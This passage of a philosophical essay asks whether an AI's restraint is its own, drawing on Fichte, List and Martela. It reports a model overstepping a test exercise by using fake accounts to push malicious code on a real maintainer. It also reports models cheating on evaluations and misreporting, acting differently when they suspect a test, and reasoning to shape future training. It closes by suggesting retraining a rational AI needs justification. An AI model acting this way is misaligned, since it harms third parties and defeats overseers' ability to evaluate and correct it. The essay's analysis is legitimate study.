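How much this matters depends on how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 also wondered about tests in 96% of its real work, it would mostly behave well there even if it did so only when it suspected a test, but only for as long as it kept wondering. In the passage cheema quotes, Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act, asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks anyone is testing or observing it. A model that leaves the salaries alone because they are private would meet this standard, since they are just as private when nobody is looking.

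XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Both explanations could be right. If trainers reward restraint mostly in situations that look like tests, they should expect restraint in those situations.

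### Knowing a reason and ignoring it

The disagreement began with an accident in July 2026. In a test exercise, AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and had left internet access on, as it usually did then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

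Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* recounts the worst case. Mythos 5 first ruled out one approach because it would cause real-world harm, which it called "completely off the table". It then wavered over whether it was in a simulation while using several fake accounts to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. It continued even after it eventually concluded that the consequences were real.

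If the transcript had ended after the first step, it would have looked like a clear example of restraint, because the model had considered an option, given a good reason against it and turned it down.

Researchers later varied the model's reasons for restraint to see whether its behaviour would change. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic edited a transcript in which the model had acted on the real internet while saying that it was in a simulation, to make it clearer that the model was not in one. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions.

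Both results are strong evidence against the idea that harm to others governed the model's conduct in these cases, but they don't show that it made no difference. Showing that would require comparing how often the model attacks when it says people would be hurt with how often it attacks when it says they wouldn't. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes consequence knowledge, which is being able to explain what would happen, from consequence salience, which is the influence of that knowledge at the moment of action. People can also have one without the other, as when someone explains the dangers of smoking while smoking.

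Mythos 5 was still acting for reasons of some kind. Like the thief who waits until the student goes for coffee, it chose means to an end and allowed for what another person might do. Its overstepping is good evidence that it planned, though not that it respected anyone's sphere of action.

The incident also makes a model's own account of its restraint less informative. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for thinking its targets were simulated, and saw similar results in models from other companies. In separate tests of cheating on security exercises, AISI found cases where a model reasoned about whether an action counted as cheating and then cheated anyway, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). If a model can write down a reason to stop and still continue, then the reason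 it gives when it does stop may not be why it stopped.

### Restraint aimed at the trainers

During training, a program adjusts a model's weights according to how well its output scores. A model that understands this has a further reason to behave one way rather than another, because its behavior now affects what later versions will be like.

There is some evidence that models act on this reason. According to *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, they sometimes base their current behaviour on how it will affect future checkpoints (later saved versions of the model), and sometimes describe these as future versions of themselves. A model might do this to protect goals it believes its developers want, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

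Suppose the office assistant, still in training, leaves the salary folder closed because it expects that opening it would lead to changes in its weights. Its restraint responds to a reason, since it would open the folder if it expected no such changes. But the reason is about its own future, not about the staff. An assistant that wanted later versions to respect people's privacy would leave the folder closed and be rewarded by its trainers, and so would one that wanted later versions to read everything once training was over.

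To tell them apart, an observer would need to know what each does when it believes that no training will follow, and it is hard to establish that a system believes this. OpenAI found that by the end of one stage of training, its models' reasoning about what a test might reward had sometimes become so elaborate that researchers could not tell whether a model thought it was in training.

What a model writes about its successors is also uncertain evidence, because written reasoning can be a poor guide to why a model acts. If the reasoning is genuine, though, the model has a concept of an end and of how its present conduct would serve that end. Fichte wanted evidence of this from a rational cause, but he didn't consider that the other being might hold back to influence the observer's judgement of it.

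### Training and upbringing

Someone may object that a trained model never limits *itself*. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.2 to stay in its sandbox, so the limit is Anthropic's. AISI's cheating tests lend this some support. The five models it tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026). AISI found no clear link between capability and the rate of cheating, and concluded that training techniques had a large influence on the rate.

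People, too, learn restraint from others. A woman who returns a lost purse might have kept it if thieves had brought her up, but we still credit her, not her parents, with returning it. Fichte thinks that every human being needs an upbringing, so he can't deny that restraint is someone's own just because others instilled it.

The philosopher Frank Martela compares AI systems to growing children. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says that AI is getting closer to being an adult, who has to decide complex moral problems, and that developers who instruct it are passing on their own moral convictions.

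The comparison with upbringing is imperfect. A father who asks his daughter which socks she wants is addressing her and leaves the answer to her, while a procedure that adjusts weights by a score addresses nobody and would work the same way on a system that could never understand a reason. But much of upbringing is like this too. Parents praise and scold toddlers who can't yet follow an argument, and some of what toddlers learn this way never becomes more than a reflex. Some adults can't leave food on a plate, although they know that eating it helps no one.

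So the origin of a restraint doesn't settle whether it is the assistant's own. The observer has to test the finished model, with its weights fixed, because retraining a model, like retraining a robot, shows little about what the system itself responds to, such as where the robot's charger is. If the assistant opens the folder when the payroll manager allows it, but leaves it closed when a stranger offers a flimsy excuse, then training has made it responsive to reasons, and it now responds to them without the trainers. If no reason makes any difference, the objection is right about that refusal, which is evidence of little beyond what the trainers wanted.

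A similar test applies to whether a machine can issue a summons. Fichte infers that the summoner is rational because whoever calls on me must suppose that I can understand and decide. An assistant that asks "Shall I delete the old invoices?" and waits leaves the response to its user, but so does a dialogue box that displays "Are you sure?", which has no concept of anybody's freedom. The assistant would give evidence of supposing this about its user if it could say why it was asking, accepted "only the ones from before 2020" as an answer, and did not ask when the user had already decided.

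Mythos 5's messages to the maintainer made sense only if he could read them and say yes or no, so the model treated him as someone who decides for himself. But the fake accounts were meant to corrupt his decision. In Clarke's terms, the model showed something like cognitive recognition of the maintainer but withheld practical recognition. AISI's researchers were in the reverse position, since they gave the model room to act while trying to find out what kind of agent, if any, it was.

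### Free will without experience

Christian List ties "could have acted otherwise" to an agent's beliefs, aims and abilities, not to its exact physical state, and he applies this idea to machines in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He argues that we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does. If we do, it has free will in what he calls a pragmatic and diagnostically useful sense. He says we shouldn't look for a mysterious property, or expect the system's algorithms to be indeterministic or its behaviour unpredictable. In a 2024 draft, he had asked whether viewing the system this way was explanatorily indispensable. This is a stricter requirement, because viewing the office assistant as a chooser might be helpful long before it became indispensable.

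Martela uses much the same three conditions in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), and concludes that an agent that plays Minecraft and an imagined drone called Spitenik both meet them. The Debrief quotes him as saying that we need to assume the latest AI agents have free will if we want to understand them and predict their behaviour. To show that they have it, Martela needs evidence that their alternatives are genuine. Successful prediction isn't enough, because we can predict just as well that a polite stranger will stay outside a locked gate, even though the stranger couldn't have entered.

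An engineer can return a language model to its state just before it declined a request and run it again, which is impossible with a person. Because the program usually picks each word by a random draw, the model may comply this time. If the engineer also repeats the draws, the model will normally give the same answer as before. The draws are part of the model's state, so a different answer on the second run doesn't show that the model could have acted otherwise with the same past and the same laws.

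Kokko raises a related difficulty for List. If a person's psychological state leaves two actions open and her reasons don't decide between them, the outcome looks like a loss of control. Kokko connects this with responsiveness to reasons and thinks List's view needs refining to deal with it. The same problem arises in the sandbox: if Mythos 5.2 overstepped in 3.1% of scenarios only by chance, those cases show that it could get out, but they don't make its staying inside a choice. Changing a reason and rerunning the model many times would be more informative, because the reason's effect would show up in how often the model oversteps.

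Other philosophers doubt that language models are agents at all. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, proposes to reserve the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to", and questions whether language models qualify. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List's framework is ambiguous about what functional autonomy is, and notes that on his view a system can have free will without conscious experience. Some critics see this as a reason to reject his view, because they think only something that has experiences can have thoughts about the world or make choices based on them.

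Much of the practical dispute is about blame. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, treats free will as a matter of degree and suggests that moral responsibility may not require consciousness. If so, a system that responds to reasons well enough could bear some responsibility for what it does. Someone who thinks nothing is up to the model will hold the people who build and use it fully responsible, as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite. Martela's practical advice is compatible with either position. He wants AI developers to know enough moral philosophy to teach their systems well, and we expect something similar of parents while accepting that their children will one day be responsible for themselves.

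Whether a system can suffer is a different question from whether it acts on reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview assesses the model's conduct and its possible welfare separately. A system that weighs every reason correctly might feel nothing, and one that has only fixed refusals might feel pain. The second would deserve care because it can suffer, just as a newborn baby deserves care before it can restrain itself on principle.

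Fichte's theory of right implies that we could owe something to a reasoning machine that felt nothing. He derives rights from the need of free beings to leave one another room to act, without appealing to suffering. If an AI system were rational and free in his sense, he would have to grant it a sphere of action, and an engineer would need to justify retraining it until it gave up its aims. Someone who thinks only feelings matter would first want to know whether the retraining hurts.
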